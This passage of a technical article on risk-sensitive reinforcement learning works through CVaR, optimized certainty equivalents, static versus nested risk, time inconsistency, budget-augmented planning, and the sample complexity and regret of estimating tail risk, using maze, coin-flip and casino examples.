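Coherence also does little to settle how cautious an agent should be, because the mean and the worst case are both coherent measures. One of its requirements, positive homogeneity, is itself questionable. It requires a measure's score to double when all fines double. But if any single fine above 100 destroys the agent, doubling all fines raises the share of fatal trips on the short route from 0.88 percent to 4.2 percent, nearly a fivefold increase. A score that only doubles does not reflect this increase unless the reward includes a penalty for the agent's destruction.

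### The threshold formula and its generalisation

The formula that writes CVaR as a maximum over a free variable comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, who used it to optimise CVaR without first finding the tail. With η for that variable, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\}$$

η is a candidate threshold between bad episodes and the rest. Raising it by one unit adds 1 to the first term. It also adds one unit of shortfall in every episode whose return is below η, which lowers the total by P(R < η)/α. The two effects balance when a fraction α of episodes fall below η, which makes η the VaR.

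On the short route at α = 0.05, a threshold of η = −c gives the value −c − 128·e^(−c/32). This is −128 at c = 0, −88.5 at c = 20, −76.4 at c = 44.4 and −90.5 at c = 80. The maximum value, −76.4, is the CVaR, and the threshold that gives it, η = −44.4, is the VaR. Any other threshold gives a lower value, so an error in η can only make a policy look riskier than it is.

The expression is concave in η, so it has a single peak, and its expectation can be estimated from sampled returns. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problems it is also concave in the portfolio weights, and with sampled scenarios the problem becomes a linear programme, which standard software can solve at large scale. Their 1999 derivation assumed a return distribution without jumps. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions in which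 a single value has positive probability, like that of the short route. In reinforcement learning the expression still has a single peak in η, but the return of a neural-network policy is not concave in the network's weights, so the problem no longer reduces to a linear programme.

In the CVaR formula, a unit of return below η counts 1/α times and a unit above it counts for nothing. Other weightings give other measures. The optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) of a return is

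$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(R)=\max_\eta\big\{\eta+\mathbb{E}[u(R-\eta)]\big\}$$

where u is a utility function applied to the surplus or shortfall relative to η. Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced the idea in 1986, and Ben‐Tal and Teboulle (2007), in *An Old‐New Concept of Convex Risk Measures*, connected it to the newer theory of risk measures. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, require u to be concave and never decreasing, with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at zero (or, if u has a kink there, slopes on either side that bracket 1). Under these conditions the OCE never exceeds the mean.

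| Utility u(t) of the surplus t = R − η | Resulting measure |
|---|---|
| t | mean |
| t/α for t < 0, and 0 for t ≥ 0 | CVaR |
| (1 − e^(−βt))/β | entropic |
| t − λt² up to t = 1/(2λ), then constant | mean minus variance, if no return is far above the mean |
| −∞ for t < 0, and 0 for t ≥ 0 | worst case |

A quadratic utility eventually falls as reward rises, so Mortensen and Talebi hold it constant beyond its peak. The OCE then equals mean minus variance only if no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ). For the even chance of 0 and 100 at λ = 0.05, that limit is 10, but the better outcome is 50 above the mean. The OCE is 5, so an agent that uses it accepts the gamble, while an agent that uses mean minus variance refuses it.

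Coherence narrows the family sharply. Mortensen and Talebi cite a theorem of Ben-Tal and Teboulle by which the coherent members, leaving aside the mean and measures with infinite penalties, have a utility made of two straight lines, with slope λ₁ above zero and a steeper slope λ₂ below it, where 0 ≤ λ₁ < 1 < λ₂. Substituting this utility into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(R)=\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}[R]+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(R),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1-\lambda_1}{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}$$

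so each of these measures is a weighted average of the mean and a CVaR. The average repairs a weakness of pure CVaR, which gives an agent no reason to improve its good episodes. VaR and EVaR lie outside the OCE family.

One algorithm can handle many risk measures that share a common form. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) treat η as the agent's starting budget, which each reward reduces. At the end of the episode, the agent receives the utility of the remaining surplus or shortfall. The worst-case measure is the exception, since Mortensen and Talebi prove that no algorithm can be guaranteed to learn it from a bounded number of samples.

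### A gambler close to ruin

Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a sensible measure of risk need not be coherent. Their example is a gambler who wins or loses one dollar on each fair coin flip and must stop on reaching zero. They define risk as the probability of going bankrupt within the next k flips. A gambler with more than k dollars can't go bankrupt in that time but has the highest variance. A gambler close to zero has a high probability of bankruptcy but low variance, because the game soon ends.

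With k = 10, a gambler who holds $1 goes bankrupt with probability 0.75, and the variance of the change in their money is 4.2. A gambler who holds $11 is in no danger of bankruptcy but faces a variance of 10. Both expect to break even, so mean minus variance, applied to the change in money, is higher for the gambler with $1. Di Castro and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the probability of bankruptcy from how far the realised return lies from its expected value. The curve had a single hump, which no coherent measure can reproduce.

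They add that limiting VaR or CVaR would arguably be disadvantageous here too. This is true if the return is the change in money. The poorer gambler can lose only $1, so the CVaR of the change at α = 0.05 is −1, against −6.5 for the richer one. But if the return is the money held at the end, the CVaR is 0 for the poorer gambler and 4.5 for the richer, which correctly ranks the richer gambler as safer. Each gambler's variance is the same under both definitions. The example is therefore strong evidence against treating variance as danger, and weaker evidence against CVaR. It also involves no decisions, and a gambler who goes bankrupt loses nothing beyond the last dollar. If bankruptcy is worse than that, a measure based only on money can't account for the difference.

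### Risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

The maze gives a simple check of the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 1/α. At α = 1/3, the adversary can triple the probability of an episode with a guard from 0.2 to 0.6, which makes the mean cost 0.6 × 32 = 19.2. Calculating CVaR directly gives the same value, 6.4/α = 19.2.

The level at which CVaR switches routes can be interpreted in the same way. The short route costs 10 on average when the guard appears with probability 10/32 = 0.3125, which is 1.5625 times the original frequency. The switching level is the reciprocal of this ratio, 1/1.5625 = 0.64. An agent that optimises CVaR below this level takes the detour because it allows for the guard appearing at least 1.5625 times as often as in training.

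Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, worked this out for sequential decisions. Their adversary can multiply the transition probability at each step t by a factor δ_t, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1 and every possible trajectory satisfies

$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The CVaR of the return at level α equals the lowest mean return that can result from changing the trajectory probabilities, provided no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely. So if a policy has a CVaR of −19.2 at α = 1/3 in training, its mean return in deployment is at least −19.2 as long as no trajectory becomes more than three times as likely.

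The floor applies only to the mean, not to single episodes or to the CVaR in deployment. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best one for the conditions that arise. If the guard is rarer than in training, the cautious agent still takes its detour at a cost of 10, even though the short route would have a cost below 6.4. The guarantee also excludes events that never occur in training.

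Even a familiar event can fall outside the guarantee if it becomes more severe. Suppose the guard appears as often as before but the mean fine doubles to 64. The probability of a fine near c is then multiplied by ½·e^(c/64), which grows without limit as c increases. CVaR therefore gives no formal guarantee against this change at any risk level, although a low α may still leave enough margin.

EVaR can cover a doubling of the mean fine because its adversary has a different limit. As Ni and Lai explain, EVaR is the worst mean over all distributions Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution P is at most ln(1/α). This divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the factor by which each probability has changed, so very large factors are allowed if they apply to rare enough outcomes. Doubling the mean fine produces a divergence of 0.2 × (1 − ln 2) ≈ 0.061, which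 EVaR covers at every α up to 0.94. At α = 0.94, the short route has an EVaR of 14.9, above the new mean of 12.8, but a CVaR of only 6.8. EVaR is never lower than CVaR, because CVaR's adversary can't use any factor above 1/α, and this keeps the average logarithm within EVaR's limit of ln(1/α). The entropic measure sets no fixed limit on its adversary, but subtracts 1/β from the mean under Q for each unit of divergence.

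Under Chow and colleagues' condition, a change that repeats at every step must be much smaller than one that happens once. At α = 0.05, the factors along a trajectory may multiply to at most 20. A single change, such as a more frequent guard, can use the whole factor of 20. A change that makes a bad trajectory more likely at each of 100 steps, as a worn tyre might, can use a factor of only about 1.03 per step, because 1.03¹⁰⁰ is already about 19. Chow and colleagues consider this shared limit an advantage because it prevents the worst from happening at every step. They contrast it with nested risk, which applies the risk measure again at each step. This gives the adversary a new limit every time and leads to very conservative policies.

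## Risk of the whole episode and risk at every step

A risk measure assigns a value to a random return, but an agent collects its return in steps and learns along the way how the episode is going, so the designer has to choose when to apply the measure. Static risk applies it once, to the return of the whole episode. Nested risk (also called iterated, recursive or dynamic risk) applies it at every step, to the value of what follows. The two give the same result when the measure is the mean, but with CVaR they can differ so much that they amount to different goals.

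### Why planning backwards fails for CVaR

An agent that knows the transition probabilities and wants the highest mean return can plan backwards from the end of the episode with the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

Here V_t(s) is the best expected return from step t onwards, starting in state s. Once the agent has these values for step t + 1, it computes the values for step t by comparing actions, without considering whole histories.

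Two properties of the mean make this possible. First, the mean return of an episode is the average of the mean returns after each possible first step, weighted by their probabilities. Second, a better continuation after one of those steps raises the overall mean whatever the agent does after the others, so the agent can choose the best continuation from each state separately.

CVaR lacks both properties. Two fair coin flips that each pay 0 or 1 give a total of 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The worst half of the episodes contains zeros and ones in equal parts, so the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.5. Planning backwards instead gives the second flip a CVaR of 0, so the two branches after the first flip score 0 and 1, and the CVaR of those scores is 0. Improving a continuation may also leave the static CVaR unchanged. If the total payoff for winning both flips rose from 2 to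 100, the static CVaR would still be 0.5, because those episodes are not in the worst half.

The gap widens with the number of steps. For a risk measure ρ, the nested score is

$$\rho\big(r_0+\gamma\,\rho(r_1+\gamma\,\rho(r_2+\dots))\big)$$

where each inner ρ uses what the agent knows by that step. With 100 fair flips, the mean is 50 and the static CVaR at α = 0.5 is about 46. The nested CVaR is 0, because each flip contributes only its worse outcome. A total of 0 requires 100 failures in a row, which happens about once in 10³⁰ episodes.

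A milder risk level at each step brings the two scores closer together. At α = 0.9, the nested CVaR of the 100 flips is 44.4 and the static CVaR is 49.0. To get 44.4 from the static measure, a designer would have to lower α to about 0.32, so the same α is much more cautious under the nested definition than under the static one.

Some risk measures avoid this problem. The worst case is the same whether it is computed over the whole episode or step by step. The same is true of the entropic measure when there is no discounting, because it depends on the expectation of e^(−βR), which the agent can compute by averaging branch by branch.

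### Plans that the agent would later reject

Static CVaR is also time-inconsistent. A plan that is optimal at the start can look suboptimal partway through, when the agent applies the same measure to the rest of the episode.

Suppose a first fair flip gives 0 or 10. After a win, the agent may take a second gamble that adds 3 or subtracts 7 with equal probability, for a mean of −2. At the start, with α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total return is 0 whether or not the agent plans to take the gamble. The worst half of episodes are those in which the first flip gave 0, and the gamble changes only the others, which end with 13 or 3 instead of 10. But if the agent evaluates the gamble only after the win, the gamble's CVaR is −7, compared with 0 for declining, so the agent refuses.

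The reversal is sharper after a bad first flip. Suppose instead that the agent is offered a gamble of +7 or −3 when the first flip gives 0. All the episodes in that branch belong to the worst half, so the static measure averages over them and the agent is risk-neutral. It plans to accept the gamble because the mean is +2. But if it re-evaluates the gamble after the flip, the CVaR is −3, so it declines.

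| Second gamble | Mean | CVaR at the start: refuse / accept | CVaR afresh: refuse / accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 or −7, offered after a win of 10 | −2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / −7 |
| +7 or −3, offered after a 0 | +2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / −3 |

The first row is more worrying for safety. Under static CVaR, an agent that good luck has put far enough ahead can take a bad risk without affecting its score. If the objective also gives the mean some weight, as some OCE measures do, the agent refuses this particular gamble. It would still accept one with a slightly positive mean and a large possible loss, as long as the loss left the return above the tail.

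An agent that optimizes nested CVaR refuses both gambles. In the second row, refusing leaves it worse off by an average of 2 in the very episodes that go badly. Over many steps, such refusals add up to the excessive caution of the coin-flip example.

Replanning can also lead to worse results for an agent that uses static CVaR. If the agent solves its problem again after the 0, with α still at 0.5, it turns down the gamble, and its CVaR over whole episodes falls from 2 to 0. To carry out the original plan, it has to remember something about the past.

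### Carrying a budget

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, found what it has to remember. They showed that optimising static CVaR reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process with an enlarged state. Their paper is about costs, but the argument carries over to returns. It starts from the threshold formula for CVaR and maximises over policies as well:

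$$\max_\pi\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-R)_+\big]\Big\}$$

This step swaps the order of the maximisations over π and η. That is always allowed, just as the largest number in a table is the same whether one searches by rows or columns.

For a fixed η, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall below η, so it can plan backwards if its state includes a record of past rewards, as for other utilities of the return. Here the record is a budget b, the amount that the agent still has to earn to reach the threshold. The budget starts at η and changes with each reward:

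$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-r_t}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by γ expresses the remaining amount in the units of the next step. With the pair (s, b) as the state, a Bellman equation holds again:

$$V_t(s,b)=\min_a\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[V_{t+1}\Big(s',\frac{b-r_t}{\gamma}\Big)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big],\qquad V_T(s,b)=(b)_+$$

The agent receives no reward during the episode, only a penalty at the end for any budget left over. Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy that depends only on s and b can do as well as any policy that uses the full history.

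The budget shows why the agent becomes careless after good luck. In the example, η = 0 is an optimal threshold. After a win of 10, the budget is −10, so the agent can lose 7 without any shortfall. If it instead receives 0, the budget stays at 0 and every unit lost adds to the shortfall.

The last step is to search over η. For a fixed policy, the expression has a single peak, but it can have several when the best policy changes with η. Each trial value of η requires solving a whole planning problem. The search is still manageable because the objective can't change by more than (1 + α)/α per unit of η. At α = 0.05 this limit is 21, so a grid with a spacing of 0.01 finds a score within about 0.1 of the best.

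Bäuerle and Ott tried the method on a casino game. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each won with probability 0.8, and may bet any whole number of units up to the current capital. The risk-neutral policy is to bet everything every time, which ends with either 160 units or nothing. This policy is still optimal at α = 0.877. At α = 0.025, the best policy is to never bet and keep the 5 units. Between these levels, the bets shrink gradually as α falls. In 100,000 simulated runs, the policy for α = 0.508 had a CVaR of 12.3 at that level, while betting everything had a CVaR of 0.

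They also point out that the designer can avoid the inconsistency by fixing η instead of α. The objective is then the expected shortfall below a target, and an agent that updates its budget after each reward never has a reason to abandon its plan. However, the designer no longer controls α, because η determines the level for which the policy is optimal.

The budget is a continuous variable, which researchers long regarded as a serious drawback. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, keep the computation manageable by rounding rewards to a grid, and later learning algorithms also use the budget. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) extends the idea to VaR by tracking what is left of a target in the same way, but minimising the probability of missing the target instead of the average shortfall.

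### Tracking the risk level instead

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that seemed more convenient. Their agent tracks a risk level instead of a budget, and the risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to put on a grid. A single computation was also supposed to find the best policy for every starting α, whereas the budget method needs a new search over η for each one.

Their starting point was a theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler about how the tail of a distribution divides among the possible next states. If state s follows with probability p_s, then

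$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_\zeta\sum_s\zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s)$$

ζ_s is the share of the worst episodes that pass through s, and the shares add up to 1. The new risk level αζ_s/p_s is the fraction of the episodes through s that belong to the tail, so it can't exceed 1. In the example with the gamble of +7 or −3, the whole tail comes from the branch where the first flip gave 0. The risk level there rises from 0.5 to 1, which is why the agent becomes risk-neutral.

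The theorem is correct for a given policy. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues put the choice of action inside the minimum, so that the agent chooses the best action for each state and risk level. Several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles adopted this step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting policy can be suboptimal however fine the grid of risk levels is.

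Their counterexample has only one decision and uses α = 0.5. An episode starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action that yields 0 and a risky one that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4.

With the safe action, half of the episodes return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, 20 percent of the episodes return −50, 50 percent return 10 and 30 percent return 100. The worst half consists of the 20 percent that return −50 and another 30 percent that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The safe action is therefore better, and the best possible CVaR is 0.

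Now let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from state 1. Since α and the probability of state 1 are both 0.5, ζ is also the risk level in that state. The sum in the theorem takes these values:

| ζ | Risky action | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest value over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The correct procedure finds the lowest value over ζ for each action and then picks the better action, which gives 0. Chow and colleagues' method instead picks the better action for each ζ before finding the lowest value. The result is 4, which is not the CVaR of any policy.

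In terms of the adversary in the dual form of CVaR, the method lets the agent answer after the adversary has moved. If the adversary takes the whole tail from state 1, the agent switches to the risky action, which has a mean of 40 in that state. If the adversary takes only a small share, the agent plays safe. A real agent has to commit to an action first, and which episodes count as the worst then depends on that action. In general,

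$$\max_\pi\min_\zeta\;\le\;\min_\zeta\max_\pi$$

and the two sides can differ. A finer grid only brings the computed score closer to 4.

In this example the score is wrong, but the agent might still choose correctly because the two actions are tied at the critical ζ. Hau and colleagues also built a case with three actions in which the agent chooses wrongly. At α = 0.5, the method predicts a CVaR of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action would achieve 50. They can make the loss arbitrarily large by changing one reward.

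*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces the error in this second case to a contradiction in how risk levels are assigned. The computed policy takes action 1 in the critical state if the risk level there is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. The method calculates that the level stays at 0.5, so the agent takes action 2. Half of the episodes then pass through the critical state and return 0, and the other half return 200. Since the worst half is made up of the episodes that pass through the critical state, the correct level there is 1, but at that level the policy would have taken action 1. No assignment of risk levels is consistent with both the policy and the tail it produces, and the paper proves that the score is wrong exactly when no consistent assignment exists. The error is always an overestimate, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

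The paper also shows that a single policy can't serve all risk levels. In the same environment, the best actions for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are actions 2, 3 and 1 respectively, but the correct risk level in the critical state is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level must act the same way in all three, so it is wrong in at least two. The paper advises training a separate policy for each level of interest, as the budget method already does.

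Two uses of risk levels survive. One is the evaluation of a policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level. With the actions fixed there is nothing to maximise, so no exchange of maximum and minimum takes place. The other is the optimisation of VaR, for which Hau and colleagues derive a similar formula with a maximum over ζ where CVaR has a minimum:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_\zeta\,\min_s\,\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(R\mid s)$$

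An agent that guarantees a return of z at level α can still let a fraction α of episodes fall below z, and it can divide this allowance among the next states as it likes. It therefore maximises over both the division ζ and the policy, and the order of these maximisations doesn't matter. The maximisation over policies can also be moved inside the minimum over states, because the agent can choose a separate action in each state.

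EVaR fares worse than CVaR because the formula Ni and Lai proposed for it fails even when there are no decisions to make. Hau and colleagues give an example in which the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and α = 0.75. The true EVaR is about 0.14, but the formula gives 0.33, which is the CVaR. They also give a correct formula for evaluating a given policy, but using it to choose the policy leads to the same failed exchange as for CVaR.

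### Markov risk measures

Nested risk avoids all this by making the Bellman equation part of the definition. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* introduced the concept of a Markov risk measure, a nested measure for which the value of the future depends only on the current state. In terms of returns, its planning equation is

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\sigma\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,V_{t+1}\big)\big\}$$

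where σ is a risk measure for a single step, applied to the values of the possible next states. If σ is the mean, this is the ordinary Bellman equation without discounting. Other choices are CVaR, the worst case, and the mean minus a multiple κ of the average shortfall below the mean, with κ between 0 and 1. With the last of these, the 100 coin flips score 50 − 25κ, so nested risk doesn't have to be as extreme as nested CVaR at α = 0.5.

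The case for the nested form rests on a theorem about time consistency. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, consider two plans that give the same reward now, where the first scores at least as well as the second from the next step on, whatever has happened by then. A measure is time-consistent if the first plan always scores at least as well today too. Static CVaR violates this in the example with the gamble of +7 or −3, where refusing is better after a 0 and equally good after a 10, but worse at the start. The theorem, which they cite from earlier work, shows that every time-consistent measure must have the nested form, given monotonicity, translation invariance for rewards already known, and a score of zero when every reward is zero. A designer who requires this kind of time consistency therefore can't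 use static CVaR.

In return, planning becomes simple. Mortensen and Talebi note that under nested OCE measures, including CVaR, discounted problems without a fixed end have a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. The agent doesn't need a budget or a record of past risk levels.

But the nested score depends on how the designer divides time into steps. If the agent sees the 100 flips one at a time, their nested CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0. If it sees them in ten batches of ten, the value is about 37.7, and if it sees them all at once, the value is the static 46. The payoffs are the same in each case. Unless the designer adjusted α, a robot whose controller makes ten decisions a second would be more cautious than one in the same surroundings whose controller makes one.

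Nested CVaR is sometimes less cautious than static CVaR. In the casino game, a bet of one unit has a nested CVaR of 1 − 0.4/α when α is above 0.2. This is positive for α > 0.4, and the same calculation applies to every game and every amount of capital. At α = 0.508, a nested agent therefore bets everything in all five games and ends with nothing in 67 percent of runs. Bäuerle and Ott's simulations imply that the static policy for the same α goes broke in only 15 to 19 percent of runs. The nested adversary can raise the probability of losing any one game from 0.2 to at most 0.39, which still leaves an 8 percent chance of winning all five and collecting 160 units. The static adversary can discard the winning runs altogether, because losing runs make up 67 percent of the total, which is more than α. Below α = 0.4 the nested agent never bets, while the static policy still places small bets down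 to at least α = 0.08.

Mortensen and Talebi treat the two definitions as separate modelling choices. They note that static risk may let the agent enter high-risk states as long as the whole trajectory's risk stays under control, which many safety-critical applications can't accept. Nested risk controls the risk at every step, which may suit the application or be too conservative.

The choice between static and nested risk depends on whether earlier gains can offset later losses. In a day of trading they can, because only the balance at the close matters, and static CVaR applies directly to that balance. But the time a delivery robot saves in the morning doesn't compensate a pedestrian it hits in the afternoon, so nested risk is the better choice there, provided that the steps correspond to real units of the task, such as single trips, and that the designer sets α with the number of steps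 in mind. Nested risk also suits tasks in which a new operator may take over midway and reassess the remaining plan. If the main concern is ruin over the whole episode, as in the casino, nested CVaR can miss it, and a static measure or a direct penalty for ruin is a better choice.

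## How many episodes it takes to estimate a tail

The planning methods above assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to use the plain Monte Carlo estimate, which for static CVaR is the average of the lowest αN of N sampled returns. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, the estimate averages 20 returns and uses the other 380 only to identify which 20 are lowest.

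### The standard error of a tail average

For large N, the variance of this estimate is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((v-R)_+\big)}{\alpha^2N},\qquad v=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)$$

This follows from the threshold formula for CVaR. Sorting and averaging gives the same number as replacing the expectation in that formula with a sample average and maximising over η. The best η for the sample differs slightly from v, but this barely changes the estimate because the expression is flat near its peak. The estimate therefore behaves like v minus 1/α times the average shortfall below v, and the variance of an average of N independent terms is 1/N of the variance of a single term.

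On the short route through the maze, the shortfall below v = −44.4 is zero in 95 percent of episodes and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with mean 32. Its variance is 0.05 × 2 × 32² − 1.6² = 99.84. Dividing this by 400α² = 1 gives the variance of the CVaR estimate from 400 episodes, so its standard error is about 10. The standard error of the mean is 19.2/√400 = 0.96. To estimate CVaR with the same absolute accuracy as the mean, the agent needs 39,936/368.64 ≈ 108 times as many episodes.

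| Risk level α | CVaR, short route | Standard error, 400 episodes | Episodes for a standard error of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | −6.4 | 0.96 | 400 |
| 0.5 | −12.8 | 1.9 | 1,600 |
| 0.2 | −32 | 4.8 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | −76.4 | 10.0 | 43,000 |
| 0.01 | −127.9 | 22.6 | 221,000 |

The last row is rough, because with 400 episodes the estimate rests on only four returns.

Three causes multiply to give the factor of 108. If exactly a fraction α of returns lies below v, and σ_tail is the standard deviation within that fraction, then

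$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big((v-R)_+\big)}{\alpha^2}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2}{\alpha}+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big)^2$$

Only one episode in twenty belongs to the tail, which multiplies the number of episodes needed by 20. Returns inside the tail also vary more than returns overall, with a standard deviation of 32 instead of 19.2, which multiplies the number by another 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.95 comes from not knowing where the tail begins. The number of episodes below the true threshold averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If only 14 fall below it, the lowest 20 include six from above it, and the estimate is too high.

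Whether the agent needs equal absolute accuracy depends on which policies it is comparing. With 400 episodes it can tell the two routes apart, because their CVaRs differ by 66.4, more than six standard errors. Policies that differ in the size of their fines are no harder to compare by CVaR than by the mean. If a second short route had an average fine of 30 instead of 32, the difference in means would equal one standard error after about 4,300 episodes per route, and the difference in CVaRs after about 3,300. The factor of 108 applies in full to a change that saves the same small amount in every episode, such as a slightly shorter path, because it raises the mean and the CVaR equally but the CVaR estimate is far noisier.

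### Small samples and heavy tails

The estimate is also biased upwards, so on average it makes a policy look safer than it is. This happens because the estimate is a maximum over η of a sample average, and the agent chooses η to fit that sample. The average of such maxima is at least as high as the true maximum. With 20 episodes at α = 0.05, the estimate is the lowest return, which on the short route averages −63.7, against a true CVaR of −76.4. The bias falls from 12.7 to 2.9 with 100 episodes and to 0.8 with 400, where it is small next to the standard error of 10. Averaging the estimates from many small batches doesn't reduce the bias. Twenty batches of 20 episodes contain as much data as one batch of 400, but the average of their estimates still centres on −63.7.

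The standard error formula requires the shortfall to have finite variance. If the chance of a fine above c fell only in proportion to c^(−1.5), the mean and the CVaR would be finite but the variance would not. The error would then shrink in proportion to N^(−1/3) instead of N^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold would take 1,000 times as many episodes instead of 100.

A bounded return has finite variance but can cause the same problem in practice. Suppose that one trip in 10,000 also ends in an accident that lowers the return by 10,000. This lowers the mean by 1 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20. A batch of 400 episodes has a 96 percent chance of containing no such accident, in which case the standard error computed from it does not reflect this risk. If the batch does contain one, the CVaR estimate drops by about 500.

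### Two coins that are hard to tell apart

A better estimator could reduce the number of episodes needed, but only up to a limit. Wang and colleagues prove this in their 2023 paper on CVaR, using two nearly identical reward distributions. Both give a reward of 1 or 0, but the probability of a 1 is 1 − α in the first and 1 − α + ε in the second.

If α = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the first coin fails in 1 percent of flips, so its worst 1 percent is all zeros and its CVaR is 0. The second fails in 0.9 percent of flips, so its worst 1 percent is nine-tenths zeros and one-tenth ones, and its CVaR is 0.1. In general the CVaRs differ by ε/α, which in this example is a hundred times the difference in failure probability.

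No method can tell the coins apart without seeing enough failures. In 10,000 flips the first coin fails 100 times on average and the second 90 times, with a standard deviation of nearly 10 for each. Even then the difference is only about one standard deviation. The information in a single flip, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coins, is of order ε²/α. For a CVaR gap of Δ = ε/α, the required number of flips is therefore of order

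$$\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{\alpha\Delta^2}$$

With α = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, this is 10,000. Telling apart two means that differ by 0.1 takes on the order of 100 flips.

The Monte Carlo estimate already comes close to this limit. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall below the VaR does too, and it is positive in at most a fraction α of episodes. Its variance is therefore at most α, and the variance of the CVaR estimate is at most about 1/(αN). In the worst case, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy has to grow like 1/α, but not as fast as 1/α².

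### Regret while learning

An agent that learns by acting also has to decide which policies to try. Its regret is the total shortfall, over K episodes, between the CVaR of the best policy and the CVaRs of the policies it used. In a bandit problem, where each episode is a single choice among A actions, Wang and colleagues use their coins to show that for every learning algorithm and every α below 1/2 there is a problem with expected regret of at least

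$$\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(A-1)K}{\alpha}}$$

once K is large enough. The corresponding rate for the mean is √(AK), so at α = 0.01 the bound is ten times higher. They extend it to sequential problems with S states by building a tree in which only the last step gives a reward. Choosing a path through the tree amounts to choosing among a very large number of coins, and the bound becomes of order √(SAK/α).

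Their algorithms come close to these limits through optimism. For each action, the bandit algorithm estimates the average shortfall below each candidate threshold and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which makes the action's CVaR look as good as the data allow. It then takes the action with the highest optimistic CVaR. If the action is worse than it looked, new data soon correct the estimate. After n trials of an action the margin is

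$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha\log(AK/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{\log(AK/\delta)}{n}$$

where δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails. The α under the root comes from the bound on the variance of the shortfall. With a margin that left it out, the agent would explore actions for longer than necessary. The resulting regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow like √K.

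For sequential problems, they combine the same optimism with planning over states and budgets. They prove a regret bound of order √(SAK)/α in general, and √(SAK/α) if every policy's return has a probability density that never falls below some positive value. The best earlier bound, by Bastani and colleagues, was √(S³AHK)/α, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The density condition excludes returns like those of the short route, which have a positive probability of being exactly zero, and even the coins used to prove the lower bound.

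Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removed the condition without changing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues had used it to show that the budget the agent selects is close to the true α-quantile. For the first coin that is impossible, because every budget between 0 and 1 gives the same CVaR. Chen's proof shows that finding the quantile is unnecessary. A budget of 0 always scores 0, since non-negative rewards can't fall short of it. The agent picks the budget b with the highest optimistic score, so

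$$b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\widehat V(b)\ge 0$$

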